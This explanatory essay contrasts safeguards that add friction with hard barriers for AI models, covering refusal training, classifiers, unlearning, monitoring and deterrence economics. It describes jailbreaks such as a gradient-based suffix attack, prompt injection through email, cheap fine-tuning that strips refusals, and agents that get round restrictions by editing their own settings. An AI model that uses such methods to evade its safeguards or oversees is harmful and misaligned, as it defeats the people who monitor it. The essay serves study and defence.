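# Friction versus impossibility in AI safety mechanisms

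## Two kinds of safeguard

In AI safety, a safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether through misuse or through the system's own actions. Some safeguards make a harmful act slower, more expensive or riskier. Others remove something the act requires, such as knowledge, a permission or enough computing power. Developers use both, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much to rely on each, especially when an attacker is persistent and skilled or can use an AI model to do the work.

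Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text they receive. A model stores what it learns in its weights, usually billions of numbers that set how strongly each small processing unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers step by step. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further.

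A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line, so that its text triggers actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines an agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

### One request, stopped in two ways

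Suppose someone asks two models how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. One learned the procedure from its training text, and its developer later trained it to decline such requests. The other never saw the procedure, because its developer removed the relevant documents before training. Neither provides the procedure, and if both reply that they cannot help, they look the same from outside even though the behaviours differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats declining for safety and declining for lack of knowledge separately, each with its own training data.

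A model that declines a request still has the ability to fulfill it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites work indicating that safety training often amounts to a "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps.

It is also possible to train a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, at least on a small scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. They removed medical passages from a large collection of web text and trained models on the rest. Their largest models scored around chance on questions from American and Indian medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The models still answered everyday health questions, but they were correct about a tenth as often as a model trained on all the text.

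These examples show two kinds of safeguard. Friction raises the time, money, skill or risk that a harmful act requires, but leaves the act possible. A hard barrier removes something the act needs, so that more effort of the same kind does not help. The test for telling them apart is whether more effort of the same kind eventually succeeds.

Persistence may well work against a model that knows a procedure but declines to give it. The person can reword the request, wrap it in a story or split it into innocent-looking parts, and one of these versions may get through. An input that gets through is called a jailbreak. Rewording doesn't help if the model never learned the procedure. The model might occasionally guess a detail correctly, but the person asking cannot tell which guesses are correct.

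The test matters because even a small chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. A safeguard that lets through one attempt in a thousand has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts, and a 99% chance in five thousand. If the attempt lacks something it needs, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of success over any number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and an operator who notices them can close the account.

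If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. At ten cents an attempt and one success in a thousand, that is $100, which would deter someone acting on a whim but would hardly deter a funded group. The work factor is the cost of defeating a safeguard compared with the attacker's resources. Testers now estimate that cost for commercial models. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for each model and type of danger.

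The words "of the same kind" are important to the definition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text after filtering out material related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Coaxing such a model is useless, but giving it the missing document is a different kind of effort and can work. A claim that a safeguard is a hard barrier is therefore incomplete without a description of what the safeguard removes and which efforts the removal defeats.

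### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote about shared computers, where the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of their eight design principles recur often in work on AI agents. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

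"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists eight design principles and adds two ideas from physical security, which it describes as an imperfect fit for computers. One of these is work factor, which compares the effort needed to get past a safeguard with the attacker's resources. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one guess every five seconds at a terminal needs about 26 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

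They call the fit imperfect because many computer protections have no work factor that anyone could calculate, since defeating them by systematic attack "may be logically impossible". One of their own examples is the descriptor register, a piece of hardware that holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may reach. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers, so a request for an address outside the range fails however many times the program repeats it.

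That leaves the attacker with indirect strategies, such as waiting for a hardware fault or searching for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. The register also protects nothing if the program can rewrite it, so the design needs another mechanism that lets only a trusted supervisor program do so. They warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

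In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues applied the distinction to attackers who use language models. Their paper, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describes tests in which a model built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, found and exploited flaws in widely used software. They concluded that some defences which make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may need re-examination, because models run at scale get through tedious steps quickly. They wrote that mitigations that rely mainly on friction may become considerably weaker against attackers who have a model's help, while hard barriers remain important. Their examples of hard barriers include randomizing memory addresses, although this is a borderline case.

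Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) turned the point into advice for security teams. It classes rate limits and login codes sent by text message as friction, and recommends controls that hold even against an attacker with "unlimited patience", such as credentials tied to a physical device or the absence of a network path.

Both documents concern operating systems, browsers and company networks, so applying them to safeguards on AI models is an inference. It is a fairly short one, because rewording a forbidden request a few thousand times is also tedious work that a program can do. In the arithmetic above, automation lowers *c*, the effort each attempt takes, and a skilled searcher raises *p*. Neither change helps an attacker where *p* is zero. A capable optimizer is a person, program or AI model that searches persistently and skilfully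 for any route to its goal. It is the hardest case for both kinds of safeguard because it will also look for the indirect strategies.

### Six common safeguards

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests it could fulfil. Monitors check a model's activity while it is in use. The most common is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A confirmation prompt pauses an agent before a risky step until a person approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an earlier form of this safeguard in the 1975 glossary, where they define a "prescript" as a rule that brings in human judgment before access, so that abuse "is discouraged".

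Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model. Privilege separation divides a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input cannot itself take sensitive actions. (In the 1975 paper, the similar phrase "separation of privilege" refers instead to a lock that needs two keys.) Hardware limits cap the computing power available to a model. For example, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits, inaccessible to any software on the machine, that slow a chip's memory system while a model is running.

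| Safeguard | What it leaves possible | What it takes away | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Getting the answer with a different wording, since the model still has it | The easy answer to a plain request | Friction |
| Monitors | Anything the monitor misjudges | Unwatched use, and further tries from a closed account | Friction |
| Confirmation prompts | Any action a person approves, including one approved in haste | The agent's power to complete the step alone | Friction |
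| Unlearning | Supplying the knowledge in the prompt, or training it back in | The knowledge in the weights, if the removal worked | Hard barrier, if complete |
| Privilege separation | Harm within the permissions the exposed part still has | Sensitive actions by the exposed part | Hard barrier |
| Hardware limits | The same computation done more slowly, or on other chips | Speed or scale above the cap | Hard barrier |

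The table lists confirmation prompts as friction because the person approving a step may give way after enough requests or believe a misleading description of it, even if the software strictly blocks the agent until someone clicks. It lists unlearning as a hard barrier because of what unlearning aims to do, whether or not current methods achieve it. Bengio and colleagues note that these methods can fail to be robust and can damage other abilities. If a model still holds the knowledge in some suppressed form, the safeguard belongs with refusal training, even if its developer calls it unlearning.

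### Four adversaries

A safeguard's worth depends on who is trying to get past it.

Casual misusers have an ordinary account, a harmful idea, and little skill or patience. They ask directly, perhaps reword the question or copy a known jailbreak, and then give up. Developers take unskilled users seriously because a model could supply the skill they lack. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

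A funded and skilled misuser can pay for thousands of attempts and write software to make them. Such a person is usually an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method in response. In an analysis of attackers who use AI, Anthropic reports that the higher-risk ones build systems in which a model chains together the stages of a cyberattack with minimal human input. *AI Security Leaderboard* points to large differences between companies' safeguards, so a misuser blocked by one model can look for another with weaker safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the misuser can also retrain it and run it without a monitor.

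An outsider can attack an agent without having an account with the AI company. In prompt injection, the outsider hides text in a web page, document or email to try to redirect the agent that reads it. For example, a user might ask an agent that has permission to send email to summarize the morning's mail, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. Closing the user's account would punish the victim, and the outsider can plant the same text in many places and wait for an agent to read it. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on such attacks for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share that succeeded within ten attempts fell over that period but remained relatively high.

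The remaining adversary is an AI agent that works around a restriction, which can happen without anyone intending harm. If the agent's path to finishing a task is blocked, it may find another that its user would never have allowed. Ma and Forzani explain that this is a problem for conventional access control, which assumes that an accountable human started every process and that authorizing the person is therefore enough to establish that the program is legitimate. An agent can depart from its user's intentions while running with all of that user's permissions.

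They therefore count the agent among the attackers their hardware must withstand. They assume it can run code and interact freely with the operating system, and the only limit they assume is that it cannot alter the chip. Many everyday restrictions, by contrast, are set in software on the same machine as the agent. If the agent can edit the settings file that forbids an action, the prohibition is friction, however strict its wording.

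## The case for raising the cost of harm

Most everyday security works through friction. Breaking into a house or stealing from a shop is fairly easy, yet few people make a living at it. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, attributed this to value, locks and punishment. Criminals weigh what they stand to gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and locks only need to keep out casual intruders. Banks sell much stronger protection in safe deposit boxes, but these are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for valuables they seldom need.

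The same argument can be made for AI. Attackers have limited means and most are casual, so making attacks harder stops most of them. Operators can monitor the few who remain, and everyone else keeps a useful model. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true.

### Attackers have limited means

People with limited money, time and skill have to choose which attempts are worth making. An attempt pays when

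*pV* > *c* + *dF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success to the attacker, *c* the cost of an attempt, *d* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. Locks raise *c* or lower *p*. Police and courts supply *dF*.

Suppose success is worth $10,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so the expected gain, *pV*, is $100. If an attempt takes $150 worth of skilled work, nobody who calculates the expected return will try. If an AI model does the same work for $5, the attempt earns $95 on average. A one-in-five chance of getting caught and paying a $500 penalty raises the expected cost by $100 to $105, so the attempt then loses $5 on average.

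Cheap labour therefore reduces the cost of effort but not the penalties. In this example, an attacker whose labour is free would still only break even.

A penalty deters only if the attacker actually bears it, though. If an attacker can open a new account under a false name for $20, losing an account is only a $20 penalty, *dF* falls to $4, and the attempt is profitable. An attacker who runs a downloaded model at home has no operator watching, so *d* depends entirely on what the police notice later. AI can also raise *p*. If two attempts in a hundred succeed, the expected gain is $200 and the original penalty no longer deters.

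The premise is true of money for nearly everyone, but it is becoming less true of skilled labour, which AI models supply.

### Most attackers are casual

Many harmful requests are impulsive. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, argues that society wants some friction between a destructive impulse and the act, even though guns and fentanyl are available all over the world. On this view, the models that billions of people use should not help with every harmful request just because unrestricted models exist somewhere.

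*Is 99% Enough?*, an essay by a researcher who develops jailbreaks, applies a similar idea to skill. Its main example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack in which a program appends a string of characters to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is how". The program uses the model's internal calculations to choose promising changes, so the attacker needs access to the weights. The essay estimates that 99% of users don't know what an optimization problem is, let alone how to run this attack, so basic defences will stop them.

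The essay concludes that developers should aim to put jailbreaks out of reach of that 99%, and rely on detection and quick responses for the rest. It reasons that no one can currently prove a language model robust against every possible input, and that attackers tend to answer each new defence with a new attack. Research on defeating the most skilled attackers would continue, mainly to understand models.

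The 99% figure is a guess about what users know, and attackers are probably more skilled than the average user. Even if it were right, 1% of 100 million users is a million people. A casual user can also copy a jailbreak without understanding it, so one skilled person can enable many unskilled ones. Once a jailbreak circulates, developers can train the model to refuse it, as the essay discusses, but the extra training can make the model less useful. The premise is therefore most believable where developers find and block copied jailbreaks quickly.

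### A higher price removes most of them

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, argues that people do vastly less of something when it becomes even slightly inconvenient. He sorts activities into seven levels:

| Level | How hard the activity is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, required or heavily subsidized |
| 1 | Legal and everywhere, with minimal friction |
| 2 | Available, but annoying to get |
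| 3 | Illegal or tricky |
| 4 | Illegal, with serious efforts to stop or punish it, as with murder |
| 5 | Something the world mobilizes to prevent, as with terrorism |
| 6 | Physically impossible |

Only level 6 resembles a hard barrier. Mowshowitz thinks harmful activities belong at level 2 or above, and always at a higher level than the useful alternatives. His main example is sports gambling in the United States, which moved from level 2 to level 1 when it became available through heavily advertised phone apps. Participation rose sharply. He would move it back to level 2 without banning it.

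He also argues that some friction is "load bearing", meaning that a system may break without it. Courts can cope with the present number of lawsuits partly because filing one is expensive and annoying. Current AI moves many such activities from level 2 to level 1 or 0, and he expects more capable systems to make some activities at levels 3 to 5 easy as well. Where friction is necessary, he prefers charges to wasted time, because the money goes to someone else. Charges are also preferable under the deterrence model, because an attacker who uses AI to do the work for almost nothing still has to pay them.

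Gambling is only an illustration, because advertising grew at the same time as the apps. Car theft offers a better measurement. An electronic engine immobiliser prevents hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits when the key is absent. A European Union directive adopted in November 1995 required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) treated the rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands, because it applied according to when a car was built, regardless of the car's risk of theft.

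The researchers studied recorded thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008, which gave them 3,597 observations, each covering one model of one age in one year. Because manufacturers made the device standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, the researchers could separate its effect from those of a car's model, age and year of manufacture, and from general trends in theft.

Their working paper reported that the device cut thefts of protected cars by 72%, or 46% after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars. These figures are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which overstate large falls when read as percentages. The equivalent percentage falls are about 51% and 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser (2016)*, puts the overall reduction at 40%. It estimates that fitting 34 cars at €50 each prevents one theft, so preventing a theft costs €1,700. The working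 paper cites an estimate of about €6,600 for the average social cost of a vehicle theft.

The effect was about twice as large for cheap cars as for the rest. For executive cars, which thieves stole about four times as often as city cars, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators said the device mostly deterred joyriders and people looking for a way home after a night out, and that professionals were harder to deter. Farrell and Brown (2015) likewise found that vehicle security reduced joyriding faster and further than theft for resale.

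For some years the immobiliser was close to a hard barrier against hot-wiring, since more hot-wiring did not help, but it was only friction against car theft as a whole. A thief could still steal the key from a house or changing room, or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. The study therefore measures what happens when the easy method stops working and only harder ones remain. Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence that only a minority of thieves switched methods.

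About ten years after the immobiliser appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, the researchers Verdult, Garcia and Ege broke the encryption in one immobiliser and started the engine with a device that imitates the key. The whole process took 30 minutes. According to *Vehicle immobilization revisited*, bypass tools are now on the market, and insurers sometimes refuse to cover a model without extra security. Keyless cars are even easier to steal. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* describes how two people with cheap radio amplifiers can relay the signal from a fob inside the house. The German motoring club ADAC has tested more than 800 models and found only about 15% adequately protected.

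Car thefts in the Netherlands fell for years and then began to rise in 2021. Stichting VbV's *Jaarrapportage 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch vehicle-crime bureau, counts 7,497 stolen passenger cars in 2025, 12% more than the year before. The bureau's *Halfjaarrapportage 2026* reports 9% fewer in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. These counts include embezzled cars and cars seized by bailiffs, so they cannot show how much of the rise is due to electronic theft.

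The immobiliser supports the premise that making attacks harder stops many casual attackers. The effect lasted for a decade or more, but the immobiliser also shows that it can wear off once someone packages a professional's method as a tool that others can buy. Thieves who turned to older cars found fewer of them each year as owners scrapped them, whereas an open-weight AI model with weak safeguards remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

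### Operators can watch the few who remain

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention for truly dangerous uses. He recalls his former colleague Lampson saying that the alarm, not the lock, protects a house from burglars. An attacker needs to overcome refusals only once, but must avoid detection on every query. If each query carries an independent 20% chance of detection, someone who needs twenty queries has about a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

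Detection also helps with questions that have both good and bad uses. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for a beneficial purpose and 10% for a possibly harmful one. Refusing to answer fails the 90%, but answering also helps the 10%. An operator who answers and flags the conversation can look at the wider context. Because flagging does not interrupt the user, the operator can flag a conversation on weaker evidence than would justify a refusal.

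However, nine in ten of the people flagged in this example are innocent, and someone has to pay for the investigations. Barak acknowledges the tension with privacy, since the same monitoring could help a government surveil its population. He also recommends "know your customer" checks, which link an account to a real person. These checks help deterrence because closing an anonymous account is a very small penalty. These measures don't work on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, so the premise applies mainly to hosted models whose operators know who their users are.

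### Everyone else keeps a useful model

*Is 99% Enough?* points out that a model that refused every request would be perfectly robust but worthless. Friction is attractive because it can leave most of a model's abilities intact, whereas removing dangerous knowledge might damage some of them. But friction still burdens some legitimate users, such as security staff whose work resembles an attack.

Open-weight models are the hardest test of whether the benefit of safeguards is worth the burden, because a skilled user can train the safeguards away. Commey (2026) modelled this case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assuming that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards completely and gain as much from a safeguarded model as from an unrestricted one. Any benefit therefore has to come from the safeguards' effect on opportunistic misusers, who act only when it is easy.

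In the simple version of his model, the yearly gain from adding safeguards to an open release is

*δm* − *βfD* − *B*

Here *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and *δ* is the share of it that the safeguards deter. *D* is the defensive capability that the release spreads, *f* is the share of that capability lost to the safeguards, and *β* converts defensive capability into prevented harm. *B* is the other benefits lost, such as easier customization. The full formula also counts irreversible losses, which may be smaller with safeguards.

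Commey's illustrative values are *δ* = 0.62, *m* = 0.62, *f* = 0.13, *D* = 1.5 and *B* = 0.06, in arbitrary units of welfare. If *β* is 1, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm from misuse but lose 0.20 units of defence and 0.06 of other benefits, for a net gain of about 0.13 a year. They would break even if they deterred about 41% of opportunistic misuse. Removable safeguards can therefore be worth having, but not if misuse is rare or the burden is heavy.

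Commey also compared four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, open release with safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. He calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open release was best in 43.6% of them and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. With wider ranges, safeguarded release was best in 33.4% of cases and hosted access in 32.3%. The argument depends most on how much misuse removable safeguards deter, which nobody has measured.

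### Friction can buy time

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be useful if people prepare in the meantime. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities, and governments can write rules and train investigators. Barak notes that AI technology is advancing much faster than the institutions that have to adapt to it. He compares this with commercial aviation, which took 50 years to cut its death rate per passenger kilometre about a hundredfold.

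Commey gives a formula for one version of this argument, in which selected defenders receive a model before the public does. Let *μ* be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* the yearly rate at which adversaries obtain an equivalent model elsewhere, and *τ* the length of the head start in years. The chance that a defender finishes before both the adversary and the public release is

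*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With his illustrative values of *μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries quick (*λ* = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve those odds. A longer head start is of little use if defenders cannot move faster.

The available time also seems to be shrinking. Commey cites July 2026 findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. The institute also estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and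 cover only the use of the model, and the lag between releases doesn't measure how long an adversary needs. Still, the findings suggest that friction on closed models delays adversaries by months, rather than the years that the immobiliser provided.

People may also waste the time gained by delay. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet Barak notes that many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020. The argument for delay is much stronger when its proponents specify who will use the time, for what, and by when.

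### When the remaining 1% matters most

Stopping 99% of attackers is a good result if each can do a similar amount of harm, but it may achieve very little if a few can cause a catastrophe. For example, 1,000 would-be misusers might include 990 casual ones who would each cause $10,000 of harm and ten skilled ones who each have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion. The expected harm is $9.9 million from the casual group and $1 billion from the skilled one. A safeguard that stops all the casual misusers and none of the skilled ones would remove about 1% of the expected harm.

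The deterrence model also works poorly for these people. Someone who wants mass casualties may value success enormously and not fear punishment. Lampson made an exception for national security on similar grounds, because the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attackers. Commey's model cannot settle whether hosted access is better than open release, since it takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. If that cost is large enough, hosted access comes out ahead in the model however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

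Defenders of friction can reply that the people with the most dangerous motives are not always the most skilled. Many of them may be novices, whom friction could stop or at least slow down. A serious attacker would probably need many queries over a long period, which gives an operator many chances to notice. Barak accepts that someone determined to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon will not give up after a refusal, so he also wants detection and investigation.

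This reply is good when the model is hosted, its users are identified, and investigators act on warnings. It is much weaker for open-weight models, which skilled attackers can use unobserved, and for attacks by states, which have little to fear from law enforcement. *Is 99% Enough?* concedes that where no failure is tolerable, perhaps nobody should deploy a language model.

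## Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

Companies that offer AI models over the internet usually combine refusal training, safeguard classifiers and account monitoring. In the 2026 system card, the safety document released with its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes the aim as making prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable".

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model has no tendency to refuse requests. It continues whatever text it receives, and a likely continuation of a question is an answer. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, typically in two stages.

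In the first stage, they write or generate example requests and pair each with the reply they want. A harmful request gets a refusal. A harmless request that looks similar gets a helpful answer, so that the model does not learn to decline every question about bacteria. Training then adjusts the weights to make each word of the desired reply more probable, given the request and the words before it. For a request *x* and a reply made of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it minimizes

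−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. The grader is usually another model, which developers either train on human judgments or supply with a written policy. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A common version maximizes the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *r* is the score, *π* is the probability that the current model gives the reply, and *π*₀ is the probability that it would have done so before this stage. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the earlier model, and *β* sets how heavy the charge is.

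Neither training stage removes dangerous knowledge, except by accident. A refusal scores equally well whether or not the model could have answered, and the penalty for drift discourages any change larger than the score requires. The model only has to recognize a harmful request and begin its reply differently, which takes a small change. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found something like this in 13 open chat models. Refusals depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, and adding that pattern made the models decline harmless requests too.

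Developers can also move the boundary in either direction. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples near the points where earlier models had refused too much or too little. The Sol version answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. The share of safe replies to severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

The same system card gives unusually direct evidence that the withheld ability remains. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks and ran the best one on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, with blocking switched off. The jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks made answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax, but *AI Security Leaderboard* cites 2026 work in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic sells the withheld ability separately. Its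 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, and the version for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

### The first few words

Early refusal training was shallow because it mainly changed how models began their answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, compared open models before and after safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) and similar probabilities to the rest. The researchers also gave models without safety training the opening words of a refusal. These models usually completed the refusal, and by this measure they became almost as safe as the trained ones.

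Much of the training had therefore taught the models how to begin a reply. If a model got past the opening of a harmful answer, little would stop it from continuing.

In the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to fix this by adding training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through a harmful answer. OpenAI uses a different method, deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in 2024. The company trains a model on the text of its safety policies and rewards it for reasoning about them before it answers. The decision to refuse then depends on that reasoning and much less on the first word of the reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists deliberative alignment among the layers behind recent improvements in safeguards.

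Refusals have continued to improve since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is still friction, because the model retains the ability to do what it refuses to do, and Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

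### Why brief retraining removes refusals

Retraining a model to answer the requests it was trained to refuse takes very little work, because the model already has the knowledge and only the refusal behavior has to change.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time. Cutting that to 1% means shifting a single quantity, the natural logarithm of the odds, by about 9.2. Teaching a model a laboratory procedure it has never seen requires far more change, because the predictions for hundreds of particular words have to change and each depends on facts. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that retraining altered the first few tokens most, which is where refusals were concentrated.

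Ordinary retraining also does nothing to preserve a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by retraining it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Retraining on common harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, but by less.

Later models had the same weakness. *Illusory Safety* (2025), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, showed that retraining could make models comply with harmful requests. The retraining worked on an open-weight DeepSeek model and, through their makers' services, on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. FAR.AI had previously found that larger and more capable models can be more vulnerable to some attacks of this kind.

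A company that hosts a model can at least inspect the training examples a customer submits, or withdraw the service. It can do neither once the weights are public. AISI notes that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. After one person publishes a retrained copy, others can download it without retraining the model themselves.

### Filters around the model

A safeguard classifier gives a hosted model a second layer of protection that does not depend on whether the model refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented example.

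The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules stating which content is permitted and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, for instance, the rules would permit questions about household chemistry and forbid instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model then used the rules to generate many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and replies. The researchers had it rephrase and translate the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless conversations to reduce false alarms, then trained the classifiers on the combined data. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases.

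One classifier reads the user's input before the model answers. Another reads the model's output as it appears. After each token, it estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

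The improved version was much more practical to use. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

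A system that had looked unbreakable in one contest broke in the next after a similar number of hours, though the version and the participants were different. A crowd's total hours are also a poor guide to how long one attacker would need, since most participants contribute nothing to the eventual success.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which fixes a gap between the two filters. The original output classifier checked the reply without the request, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent on its own. The new "exchange" classifier checks both together. To offset the extra computing, Anthropic put a first stage in front of it that uses linear probes, simple formulas that take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and need almost no computing beyond what the model has already done.

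The system saves computing because its second stage rarely runs. If a full classifier uses 25% as much computing as the model and only 2% of conversations reach it, that stage adds an average of 0.5% to the model's computing. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with running their exchange classifier on everything, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it, spent more than 1,700 hours on this one and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

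Other deployed systems now look similar. In GPT-5.6 Sol, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause the reply if it seems about to become harmful, while a separate check determines whether it can continue. A fast classifier also sorts every conversation by topic and passes those about biology or cybersecurity to a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately so that an input that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

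OpenAI reports that the whole monitoring system catches 94.8% of harmful cases in its biology test and 80.6% in its cybersecurity test. The tests include deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to ordinary attacks. If misses were independent, the chance that five harmful cybersecurity steps would all get through would be 0.194⁵, or about 1 in 3,600. With a universal jailbreak, misses are no longer independent, because the method that conceals the first step also conceals the others. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort would grow exponentially if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one.

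A company's choice of which requests to block depends partly on how many legitimate users it is willing to inconvenience. In a post on the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. The classifiers aim to block prohibited and high-risk uses. They also block a large fraction of low-risk uses, a deliberate "safety margin" that Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

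### Accounts, bans and patches

Refusals and classifiers act on a single conversation. Operators can also raise the cost of trying again.

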